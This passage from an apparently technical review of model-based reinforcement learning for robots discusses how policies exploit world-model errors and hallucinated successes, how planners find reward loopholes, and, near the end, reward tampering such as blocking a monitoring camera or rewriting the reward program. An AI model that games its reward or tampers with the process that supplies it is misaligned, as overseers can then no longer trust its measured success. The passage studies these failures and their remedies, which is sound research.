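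Raising the temperature makes such movements less reliable, because the same movement no longer always has the same result. But at a temperature of 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less, although its scores in the real game also varied less. The best setting depends on the task, and Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it only by testing the agents in the real Doom game, which is much less expensive than testing on a robot.

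### Imagined success in robot videos

Robot researchers now use large video generators as world models. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A vision-language-action model outputs eight small motions. A video model then generates eight images of what would follow, and the last four become part of the input for the next round. A separate reward model estimates from the generated images whether the robot has completed the task.

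Suppose the robot has to put a paper tissue into a box. The real gripper closes just short of the tissue, but the video model generates images in which the tissue rises with the gripper. Later images build on these and show the tissue moving to the box and dropping in. The reward model reports success, which is correct for the images it received. This is a *hallucinated success*, and training on it makes the faulty grasp more likely.

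Grasping is an obvious place for such errors. The video model in *HaWMPO* receives images of 256 by 256 pixels and no touch data. If an image covers a metre of table, one pixel spans about four millimetres, and an error of that size can make a grasp fail. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit these errors instead of learning actions that work. They cite WoVR, an earlier system for training robots in generated videos, as evidence that hallucinated rollouts mislead training.

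A world model can be exploited even when its predictions look realistic. In *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, a survey of models that combine prediction with action, Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) stress that a robot may be unable to bring about a future that looks plausible. Chen and colleagues compared image quality with hallucination in 50 short generated clips, 18 of which human annotators had marked as hallucinated. The hallucinated clips tended to score higher on a standard measure of image quality, so the measure did worse than chance at identifying them. However, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, cite a benchmark with 67,000 human judgements in which generated videos often broke basic physical rules, for example by letting objects pass through each other, and people reliably recognised these errors.

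### When predictions stay close to reality

A robot can plan with a learned model without exploiting it. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, May 2026) presents a planner that takes five action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. The planner then executes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, and suggest two reasons: the planner looked only 15 steps ahead, and replanning at every step limited the effect of any error.

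Dream-MPC's limited search probably helped too. It made 75 calls to its model for each decision in this setting, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner. It also started from the policy's actions, so it stayed close to behaviour the model had seen. On this task it scored 147 out of 1,000, against 134 for a learner that used a policy without planning, so the planner had not moved far from ordinary behaviour.

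The result therefore shows that a model can predict accurately under light optimisation on one task, but not that it would stay accurate under a harder search. In Spieler and Behnke's other experiments, looking further ahead or adjusting the actions more often sometimes lowered the robot's real score. They think an inaccurate model may be the cause, particularly when the planner looks further ahead than the model did in training.

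### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest remedy is to stop a rollout before its errors grow large. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with a training cycle much like Dyna's. It runs the current policy in the model from each of many recorded states, for a few steps rather than one, and trains a model-free actor-critic learner on the resulting transitions.

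Each rollout starts from a state that really occurred, so an error has only a few steps to grow. In the unstable example above, the error stays within 6 millimetres over five steps but can exceed a metre over fifty. The safe-horizon theorem also supports short rollouts, since a less accurate model is safe only over a shorter horizon. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) report in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that methods in this family give the best results when the robot's state is a list of joint positions and speeds.

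Short rollouts don't look far ahead. If a drawer takes fifty steps to open, a five-step rollout from the start never reaches the reward, so the critic has to estimate what comes afterwards. This makes the learner less exposed to errors in the dynamics model and more exposed to errors in the value estimates. Short rollouts also don't prevent every exploit. If the model wrongly predicts that pressing on the drawer's top edge will open it, a single step can be enough to mislead the robot.

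Fröhlich and colleagues allow longer rollouts by using the model only to predict how a change of action changes the outcome. Let $\hat{s}_t$, $\hat{a}_t$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ be a recorded state, action and next state, and let $f$ be the model's average prediction. The corrected prediction for a new state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ is

$$s_{t+1} = \hat{s}_{t+1} + f(s_t, a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

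For example, a recorded pull moved a drawer 25 millimetres, while the model predicts 28 millimetres for that pull and 33 for a harder one. The corrected prediction for the harder pull adds the difference between the model's two predictions to the recorded movement, giving 25 + (33 − 28) = 30 millimetres. If the robot repeats its recorded actions exactly, the two model terms cancel and the rollout matches the recording, however poor the model is.

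In simulated control tasks, this correction improved on existing model-based methods, especially on harder versions of the tasks. It works best near recorded behaviour, and the predictions depend more on the model as a new policy moves further from that behaviour.

### Ensembles and penalties

Other remedies let the robot use the model freely where the predictions of an ensemble of models agree, and restrict its use elsewhere. Much of this work stems from PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. PETS trains several networks, each on a different random sample of the data. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it. During an imagined rollout, PETS picks a network at random for every step. The planner averages over many rollouts, so an action that succeeds in only one network's predictions gets a low score.

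Averaging the networks' predictions is a weak defence when most of the networks are wrong. Suppose five networks predict the return from two ways of opening a drawer. All five predict 0.6 for a straight pull. For a sideways tug, four wrongly predict 1 and one correctly predicts 0. The tug has the higher average, 0.8, so the planner chooses it.

In 2020, two methods for robots that learn from a fixed dataset added an explicit cost for disagreement. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at each step:

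$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = \hat{r}(s, a) - \lambda u(s, a).$$

Here $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If we apply the same rule to the whole return in the example, with the standard deviation as $u$ and $\lambda = 1$, the tug's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the pull's stays at 0.6, so the planner now chooses the pull. Yu and colleagues proved that their method improves the policy under certain conditions, chiefly that the penalty is at least as large as the harm the model's error could cause.

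MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead stops the rollout when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the policy cannot collect imagined reward from states where the model has little training data. With a threshold of 0.3, the rollout in the example would stop at the tug, whose standard deviation is 0.4.

Both methods require training several models and choosing $\lambda$ or the threshold. If the setting is too lenient, the robot can still exploit errors in the model, and if it is too strict, the robot is confined to what its data already covers.

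### Using the model only where it is reliable

Frauenknecht and colleagues developed the threshold idea for robots that keep collecting data. They observe that sampling from an ensemble turns disagreement between its networks into extra randomness. If five networks predict slightly different gripper positions, the rollout jumps between them, and over many steps the imagined robot behaves far more erratically than the real one.

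The Infoprop method combines the networks' predictions, giving more weight to networks that predict a narrower range of outcomes. If one network predicts 10 millimetres with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 16 with a standard deviation of 2, the first receives four times the weight and the combined prediction is 11.2. The method stops a rollout when the current state and action are too uncertain, or when the small uncertainties along the way add up to more than a set limit. Rollouts can therefore run longer where the data is better.

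The team tested the method on the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot that needs very frequent motor commands. The robot collected data, a laptop added it to the dataset, and a computer cluster retrained the models and ran many imagined rollouts in parallel. The robot then tried the new policy and collected more data. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that planned with equations of motion. This shows that the whole system works on hardware, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of handling uncertainty, because the conventional controller did not learn from data. The method replaced real driving time with a large amount of computing.

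The same group used the idea to make exploration safer. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a second policy as a filter that replaces any action the models predict would lead to a failure or to states where their predictions are uncertain. Frauenknecht and colleagues report a hundredfold reduction in failures compared with methods that only keep the average number of failures within a set limit. The filter does not strictly guarantee safety, because it learned from the same models.

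### Lower rewards for hallucinated success

Comparing several large video generators would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to detect hallucinations. They gave the video model actions from recorded attempts, both successful and failed, and scored each generated clip against the recording on image similarity, distances in the scene, object motion and image quality. Imagined attempts have no recording, so the detector learned to predict this score from the generated clip and the actions. On the 50 clips with human labels, it gave a random hallucinated clip a higher score than a random clip without hallucinations about 94 per cent of the time.

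During training in the video model, the detector's score $H$, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward $R$:

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H) R.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a success with $H = 0.8$ receives a reward of 0.76 and one with $H = 0.2$ receives 0.94. The policy learns from how each clip's reward compares with others in the same group, so it moves towards the more reliable success. But at this setting the formula can remove at most 30 per cent of the reward. If every other attempt in the group fails and receives zero, a badly hallucinated success still has the highest reward, and training reinforces it. The formula also has no effect when the video model wrongly shows a failure, because the reward is already zero.

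Chen and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The starting policy had learned by imitation from one demonstration per task. The table shows success rates after 200 training steps.

| Tasks | Before training in the video model | Without the penalty | With the penalty, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
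| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Practising in the video model without the penalty produced most of the improvement, so the errors in its videos did not make the practice useless. The penalty clearly helped on the spatial tasks and helped slightly on the object tasks, but it lowered success on the goal tasks. With $\alpha = 1$, success on the goal tasks reached 66.2 per cent, so the right penalty strength differs between tasks. *HaWMPO* is inconsistent about whether the main results used a separate setting for each set of tasks, but the figure it reports there for the goal tasks is the one for $\alpha = 0.3$.

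Chen and colleagues tried two tasks on a physical G1 robot, putting a tissue into a box and placing headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and the new method in 32. The difference of three between WoVR and the new method could easily be chance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Repairing the model with preferences

Penalties are meant to keep the robot away from the model's errors, but they don't correct them. RENEW aims to correct the errors without collecting more robot data. Many people who could not operate a robot can still tell that a cup should not pass through a table, and RENEW relies on this ability.

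A person sees two short imagined sequences and picks the more physically realistic one. The question has to be about realism rather than task success. If the model lets a robot pass through a wall, the robot reaches the goal sooner, so a person judging task success might prefer that sequence and reinforce the exploit.

Training then adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the preferred sequence. For a sequence $\sigma$, let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its transitions. The predicted chance that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is

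$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1)]}}.$$

If the model assigns the realistic sequence a log-probability of −2 and the impossible one −1, the formula gives only a 27 per cent chance that the person picks the realistic one. When the person picks it, training raises its probability relative to the other. Most of RENEW's queries are about states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, and it recalculates these differences after each round.

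Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on small simulated tasks such as mazes and sliding puzzles. In place of people, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied error-free preferences. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 preferences raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were spread evenly over all states. In the largest mazes, of 20 by 20 cells, the advantage over evenly spread questions shrank to less than two percentage points.

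Each preference contains little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made an already trained model less accurate, while RENEW improved it.

These experiments measured the model's average prediction accuracy, and an improvement in that average does not show that a planner would find fewer exploits. The method also depends on people being able to see the model's errors. A person can easily reject a video of a tissue passing through the side of a box, but may be unable to tell from a video whether a gripper has enough friction to hold a glass.

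### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement among models reveals an error only if the models make different errors. If all five models in the drawer example predict a return of 1 for the sideways tug, their standard deviation is zero. MOPO then subtracts nothing, MOReL lets the rollout continue, and nothing prompts RENEW to query the tug. The models can easily make the same mistake, as can critics that share a replay buffer. For example, if no camera shows the catch that holds the drawer shut, none of the models can learn about it.

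Frauenknecht and colleagues say that disagreement indicates a model's error well when the model is flexible enough to represent the real dynamics. Ibarz and colleagues, however, found it particularly hard to get accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks. Disagreement among critics can also be an imperfect measure of error. In a simulated task with a running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes in which Dream-MPC's critics disagreed more had much lower returns (rank correlation −0.80), but that disagreement was much less closely related to the actual error of the value estimates (correlation 0.46).

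A penalty also becomes part of what the optimiser maximises. A policy can raise its penalised return by finding behaviour that the model predicts accurately, or behaviour whose prediction errors the detector misses. A detector that catches most hallucinations in ordinary rollouts may therefore catch fewer after a policy has trained against it.

### Models that disregard the robot's actions

A model can make accurate predictions and still be useless for choosing between actions. Suppose it is trained only on successful demonstrations of a robot pushing a cube to a target. The cube reaches the target in every demonstration, so the model can achieve a low error by predicting that the cube will arrive, almost regardless of what the robot does. A planner that uses this model will get nearly the same prediction for a good push and a poor one.

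Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a test for this. They change an action slightly and compare the real change in the outcome, $\Delta$, with the predicted one, $\hat{\Delta}$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

If a harder push moves the cube an extra 10 millimetres and the model predicts an extra 4, the error is 0.6. A model that ignores the action predicts no extra movement, so its error is 1.

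One study retrained the dynamics part of an existing world model on different data, using 100,000 interactions each time. One version learned from expert demonstrations, and another from demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two predicted future states about equally well, but the version trained with noise was better at predicting the effect of a changed action, by about 16 per cent when pushing a cube and about 48 per cent when inserting a peg. Recording some imperfect actions therefore taught the model about consequences missing from the expert data.

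The test covers two simulated tasks and requires restarting the world from exactly the same state, which is impossible in a real kitchen. Gaggar and colleagues also leave open how closely this error relates to success in planning. Their result still exposes a gap in the other remedies, because models trained on the same successful demonstrations may all predict that the cube will arrive whatever the robot does, much as the monsters never shot in the lowest-temperature version of the Doom model. The correction by Fröhlich and colleagues depends even more on correctly predicting the effect of a changed action, because it uses the model only for that.

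### Caution that rules out good behaviour

Behaviour with an uncertain outcome can still be good. If the sideways tug opens the drawer, the penalty in the earlier example makes the robot choose the worse option. A robot limited to a fixed dataset cannot try the tug to find out. Bhamidipaty and colleagues make this objection to MOPO, MOReL and similar methods, which protect against exploitation by giving up some ability to go beyond the data.

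Dream-MPC subtracts a small penalty when its critics disagree, and experiments show that this penalty can lower performance. When Spieler and Behnke added it to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, average performance fell in all three groups of tasks they tested. Removing the penalty from Dream-MPC raised success at pressing a button from 67 to 100 per cent, although one bad training run out of three would explain that difference. On three other tasks, removing it lowered the scores slightly.

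Chen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for generated videos. A strong penalty discards clips that look imperfect but still correctly show whether the robot's actions would work. For a policy that starts from one demonstration per task, those clips may be much of the useful practice it can get.

A robot that keeps acting in the real world can act less cautiously as it learns. In the methods of Frauenknecht and colleagues, each round of real data usually enlarges the region where the models' predictions agree, which loosens the limits on the robot. The robot still has to collect data near the edge of that region, because repeating what it already does well will not show whether an untried action, such as a tug, works.

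## What a world model does to a wrong reward

A robot that keeps collecting data usually gets a more accurate world model, which leaves its planner fewer false predictions to exploit. But an accurate model doesn't correct the reward, and it makes flaws in the reward easier for the planner to find. With a perfect dynamics model, the robot with the twenty blocks would have swept them off the table on its first attempt.

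### Finding a loophole by planning

One way to isolate a flaw in the reward is to have a planner search the same simulated physics that the robot then acts in. Meser, Bhatt and colleagues did this in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (2024) with three of the 27 tasks in *HumanoidBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark for the Unitree H1 humanoid robot. Their planner searches the simulator directly and doesn't learn anything.

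In one task the robot must push a box to a target. The benchmark's reward favours speed, and the simulation ends when the box arrives, so the robot loses no reward by falling over afterwards. The planner drove the robot into postures from which it could not recover. Planning a one-second attempt took about 39 seconds on a laptop, and the robot had never practised the task.

The walking task normally ends after two seconds, and by then the planner had a fairly high score. When the team let the simulation continue, its median reward fell almost to zero, while a controller with a corrected reward kept earning the maximum.

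The benchmark's reward was only part of the problem. The corrected controller also scored higher on the original reward, so the planner had missed behaviour that was better even by that flawed measure. It planned only 0.35 seconds ahead when walking and one second ahead when pushing, so it did not account for falls beyond that point. Pushing is the clearer case of a wrong reward, because the task ends before a fall could lower the reward, however far ahead the planner looks.

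If a loophole turns up once in 10,000 random attempts, a model-free arm that makes one attempt a minute would need about a week of continuous work to make 10,000 attempts. A planner that compares 1,000 random action sequences before each move compares 10,000 in ten moves.

Planning alone does not provide this speed. *HumanoidBench* reports that leading reinforcement learning algorithms needed a very large number of steps even to learn walking. Two of the four it tested, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, train world models, but they had to learn the dynamics first, whereas Meser and colleagues' planner had them from the start. A model-free policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit a loophole before it runs on a real robot, as happened with the arm that opened the wrong drawer.

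A planner with a learned model can miss loopholes too. If the model has no data on blocks falling off a table, it may fail to predict that sweeping removes them from view. The reward for the loophole may also come after the end of the planning horizon, or the planner may search only near its usual behaviour. In these cases the robot has to discover the loophole by acting, much as a model-free robot does.

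### Rewards for states that cannot occur

An inaccurate model can also produce states that never occur in reality, which the reward function still has to score. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point. A hit in the middle of a target earns 20 points, and any other hit earns 10. The shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

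The learned model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model draws a garbled explosion that the real game never produces. Neither recorded games nor the game's rules determine what reward this image should get, because it appears in no recording and a reward function can give impossible images any score and still be right about every real one. For planning, the best score to give it is 20, because the same actions would have hit the middle of the target in the real game.

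Talvitie turns this into a bound on the error in a predicted value. Run the same actions in the real world and in the model, and let $s_t$ be the real state and $z_t$ the imagined state at step $t$. If $R$ is the real reward, $\hat{R}$ the learned reward function and $T$ the length of the rollout, then

$$\text{average value error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left|R(s_t, a_t) - \hat{R}(z_t, a_t)\right|\right].$$

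The right-hand side is the *hallucinated reward error*. The bound holds because a value is a discounted sum of rewards, so its error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. Older bounds include the reward function's error on real states and add the largest possible reward error whenever the imagined state is wrong, while Talvitie's bound includes only the actual difference in reward.

Suppose a bullet hits the middle of a target at the third step, earning 20 points, but the model generates a garbled image of the explosion. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. If the reward function also gives the garbled image 20 points, that step adds nothing to the error. If it gives 0, the step adds $0.9^2 \times 20 = 16.2$. The older bounds add at least 16.2 in both cases.

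The new bound assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the current state, as when a planner picks them at random. It therefore doesn't cover policies that react to imagined images, although many robots now practise with such policies. A low average error also doesn't rule out a few badly overrated images that an optimiser could find.

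### Training the reward function on the model's mistakes

The bound suggests training the reward function on imagined states as a remedy. The algorithm runs the same actions in the game and in the model, then pairs each imagined image with the reward the real game gave at that step. Talvitie compared the resulting reward function with one trained only on real images and with a "perfect" one that followed the game's rules. The planner tried 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each possible action, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

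In the version where the pixel patches were too small, planning with the perfect reward function failed. That function depended on the exact explosions of the real game, which the model could not reproduce, so it gave no reward when the agent hit a target in an imagined rollout. Planning with the reward function trained on real images also did poorly. With a dynamics model trained to keep its rollouts stable, planning with the reward function trained on imagined images did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

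The learned reward functions also outperformed the perfect one when the targets' centres moved from side to side, a motion the model could not predict. A reward that is correct for the real world may therefore still be wrong for planning in a learned model.

These failures came from missing rewards, so the planner undervalued good shots. The method can also correct the opposite error, in which the predicted image of a failed attempt looks like a success, because it pairs that image with the low reward from the real attempt. However, it needs a real reward for every training example, and the learned reward function reproduces any loophole in that reward. The function is also fitted to one model's errors, so engineers have to update it when they retrain the model.

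### Reward models that score generated video

Robots that practise in generated video face the same problem. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a success classifier on real attempts and uses it to score imagined ones. The examples of success are the last eight frames of successful attempts, and the examples of failure are earlier clips from those attempts and any clips from failed ones. During practice, the classifier scores every run of eight frames in a generated video, and the attempt counts as a success if any run scores above a threshold.

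This rule gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each of 200 clips had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 18 per cent of failed attempts would count as successes. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring clips overlap and their errors are correlated. The rule also rewards a robot that puts a tissue into a box and then pulls it out again.

To reduce exploitation, Zhu, Yan and colleagues generated whole attempts, because they found that with short clips rewards are hard to define accurately and easy to exploit. They also retrained the video model on the robot's own attempts, since a model trained mostly on successes cannot depict failures accurately. The classifier's F1 score was above 0.95 on all four simulated tasks, where 1 means no mistakes. With 1,280 real attempts as data, practice in the video model raised average success from 33.6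 to 57.6 per cent, so the rewards were accurate enough to be useful.

A scorer can have a high F1 score for reading videos even when some of the videos wrongly predict what the robot would achieve. Suppose a video model imagines 100 rollouts, 20 of which would succeed if the robot carried out the same actions. The model correctly shows these 20 as successes, but it also shows 10 of the 80 failures as successes. The scorer accepts 95 per cent of the videos that show a success and rejects all the others.

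| Real outcome | What the video shows | Rollouts | Expected number rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 20 | 19 |
| Failure | Success | 10 | 9.5 |
| Failure | Failure | 70 | 0 |

A third of the rewards, 9.5 out of 28.5, go to failures. The scorer's F1 score is 0.97 when judged by what the videos show, but 0.78 when judged by the real outcomes. Even a scorer that accepted every apparent success would give a third of its rewards to failures, 10 out of 30.

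Further training may not remove these failures. The scorer does not distinguish real successes from hallucinated ones, so the reweighting formula from the drawer experiment would increase both by the same factor. If training continued until every imagined attempt looked successful, the robot would still succeed in only two thirds of real attempts.

The share of false rewards is also higher for harder tasks. If only 5 of the 100 rollouts would truly succeed and the model still drew one failure in eight as a success, about 70 per cent of the rewards would go to failures. If 60 would succeed, the share would be about 8 per cent. A robot therefore gets the least reliable rewards when it is just starting to learn a task and depends most on practice.

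The scorer also makes mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, on recordings of real robots. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and only 2 out of 5 to one that succeeded in opening a drawer. Scoring generated videos adds the world model's errors to the scorer's.

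Liang and colleagues report that some judges score a video's physical realism and its task completion separately, because a realistic video can still show a failure. Separate scores help when a video looks wrong, but a hallucinated success can look both realistic and complete. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) instead checks videos against reality, much as Talvitie did. It pairs each imagined video with a real attempt that used the same actions from the same starting point, to estimate when an imagined reward is risky to trust. In the 100-rollout example, exposing all 10 false successes would take 30 real attempts, one for each apparent success.

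Engineers sometimes use a reward model to train the video generator itself, and the generator can learn to exploit that reward model too. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found that such training produced videos that scored highly but violated the task's objective. A robot that then practises in this generator would learn from a model whose errors were reinforced because they raised the score.

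### Correcting the reward and planning again

A separate world model also makes a wrong reward easier to repair. The dynamics don't depend on what the designers want, so a planner can keep its model when the reward changes. Meser and colleagues added seven terms to the humanoid's reward to favour balance, an upright posture and gentle movements, and three more for the distances between the hands, the box and its target. The planner used the new reward immediately, without training. The robot's average squared joint speed while standing fell from 1.49 to 0.01.

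Suppose the designers of the block-moving robot put a scale under the box and base the reward on its reading. A planner whose model predicts where the blocks land can immediately rescore its options and switch to placing blocks one at a time. A policy trained on imagined rollouts needs more training, but this can take place in the model.

A model-free policy would need retraining before it stopped sweeping. Retraining might not require new attempts, because the algorithm could recompute the rewards in its replay buffer if the recordings contained enough information. But if the buffer held mostly sweeps, the critic would have little data on the alternatives.

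The planner needs new data too if its model doesn't predict what the corrected reward measures. A model trained only on images of the table may predict that the blocks disappear from view but not whether they land in the box, so it cannot predict the scale's reading. The new reward may also favour behaviour that the robot has rarely tried, where the model's predictions are less reliable, so correcting a reward can replace reward hacking with model exploitation.

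### Showing people imagined behaviour

Designers can also look for loopholes before the robot acts, by watching what its model predicts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST for this. It first trains a dynamics model on recorded experience. It then creates four kinds of imagined behaviour for a person to label as good, neutral or unsafe:

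- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which tends to include unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before

The reward models are retrained on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. A planner uses the learned reward in the real environment only after this cycle ends.

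To create a query, the algorithm looks for the behaviour $\tau$ that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ is one of the four aims and $p(\tau)$ is the probability the learned model gives the behaviour. A large $\lambda$ keeps the queries realistic, while a small one allows unrealistic behaviour that may reveal more about the reward model. Fully realistic queries worked best in a car racing game, but a navigation task needed unrealistic ones.

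In the navigation task, the agent practised near its goal but later started next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose queries came from behaviour in the practice environment failed 75 per cent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that these agents would rarely see the trap while practising, so the gap between the methods is unusually large. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the labels, so the experiment did not test whether people could judge the imagined behaviour.

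Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Another 10 hours went into judging short imagined videos, for which a contractor drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The first 500 videos showed random behaviour. The next 200 showed behaviour that the first reward model scored very high or very low.

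This reward model learned from images the dynamics model generated, as Talvitie recommends. But people labeled those images by judging what they saw, whereas Talvitie used rewards from matching real rollouts. People can score a blurred apple sensibly, but they can't correct an image that clearly shows something false.

The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A model-free agent with access to the true reward ate all three apples, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the contractors who collected the data, and took 170 hours of human work.

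The researchers had also anticipated a loophole in the curves. Because the curves rewarded being close to an apple, an agent would have earned the most by walking up to one and staying there. The team therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. In principle, an agent could also trigger this bonus by approaching an apple and quickly turning away, or by finding actions that make an apple vanish in the model.

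Rahtz and colleagues left real robots to future work. Since then, some researchers have asked people to judge whether the world model's predictions are physically possible, as RENEW does with pairs of imagined sequences. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people mark defects in generated robot videos, such as a distorted arm, an object that changes or an implausible contact. A reward model learns to detect these defects, and the researchers use its scores to retrain the video generator. The method can cover actions that no robot has tried. But it checks only whether a video is physically plausible, so a flawless video of a robot sweeping blocks onto the floor would pass even if the robot was supposed to do something else.

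### What a reviewer cannot see

A person who watches an imagined video sees only what the model can depict. Someone reviewing the block-moving robot's plans would probably notice the sweep, because the video would show blocks going over the wrong edge of the table, but would miss the failed scoop, because the model would convincingly show it succeeding.

The model doesn't always have to depict the accident. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment without any recordings that contained a fall, and the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors could see the edge approaching and gave low scores near it. This works only if danger has visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safely held to broken almost instantly. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, but the model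 would then have to predict correctly how porcelain differs.

Reviewers may also miss a loophole because they watch too few videos. If one in a hundred high-scoring videos contains it, a reviewer who watches 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. In the apple experiment, only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so an agent trained with simple labels instead of curves had few examples of success and barely managed to eat one apple. Searching for high-scoring behaviour makes loopholes more likely to appear, but a planner that searches harder after deployment may find some that the reviewers never saw.

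Real attempts can reveal what the videos leave out, but *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) notes that agents rarely judge well when to stop relying on a model's feedback and return to the real environment.

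## Interfering with the process that gives the reward

*Reward tampering* means gaining reward by changing the process that computes it or the information that process receives. A scale under the box would be a better source of reward for the block-moving robot than a camera count, but the robot could raise its reward by pressing on the scale with its gripper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. A real robot, however, works in the same room as the cameras, scales and computers that produce its reward.

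*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. The block-moving robot would do this by overwriting its counting program so that it always reports 20 blocks. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program intact but feeds it false information, for example by covering the camera. Sweeping blocks off the table is ordinary reward hacking, because the camera and the program both work as designed.

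Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended, since a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. The arm that held its gripper between an object and the camera in 2017 is a borderline case.

*MONA* (2025) includes a simple test in which an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the attempt continues and the agent can collect the reward more than once. A second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so the detour is worthwhile.

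### Rocks and diamonds

The standard example of tampering with a reward function is also a grid. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = w^{d}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + w^{r}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended weights are $w^d = 1$ and $w^r = -1$. The program starts with the wrong weights, which favour rocks. Each weight has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile switches the weight between −1 and 1. Another tile represents the user, who sets both weights to their intended values when the agent visits.

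The best policy for a standard learner is to set both weights to 1 and collect everything. If one diamond and two rocks are in the goal area, the agent then receives 3 at each step, while the intended reward is −1.

A model-free learner can step on a tile by chance and discover that this raises its rewards. A model-based learner can also plan to step there once it can predict this effect. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about this work, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter conclude that most reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper with their rewards, whether or not they use a model.

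Everitt and colleagues trace the incentive to tamper to the ways an action can affect later rewards. An action can change the state of the world, which the reward function then scores, or it can change the reward function itself. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Tampering can therefore be an instrumental goal, since changing the reward function can raise later rewards.

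### Scoring the future with today's reward function

*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes that route. The agent predicts future states as usual but scores them all with the reward function it has now. Let $S_i$ be the state at step $i$, $\Theta_i$ the reward function in force at that step, and $m$ the last step. A standard agent at time $t$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta_i)\right],$$

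while a current-reward-function agent maximises

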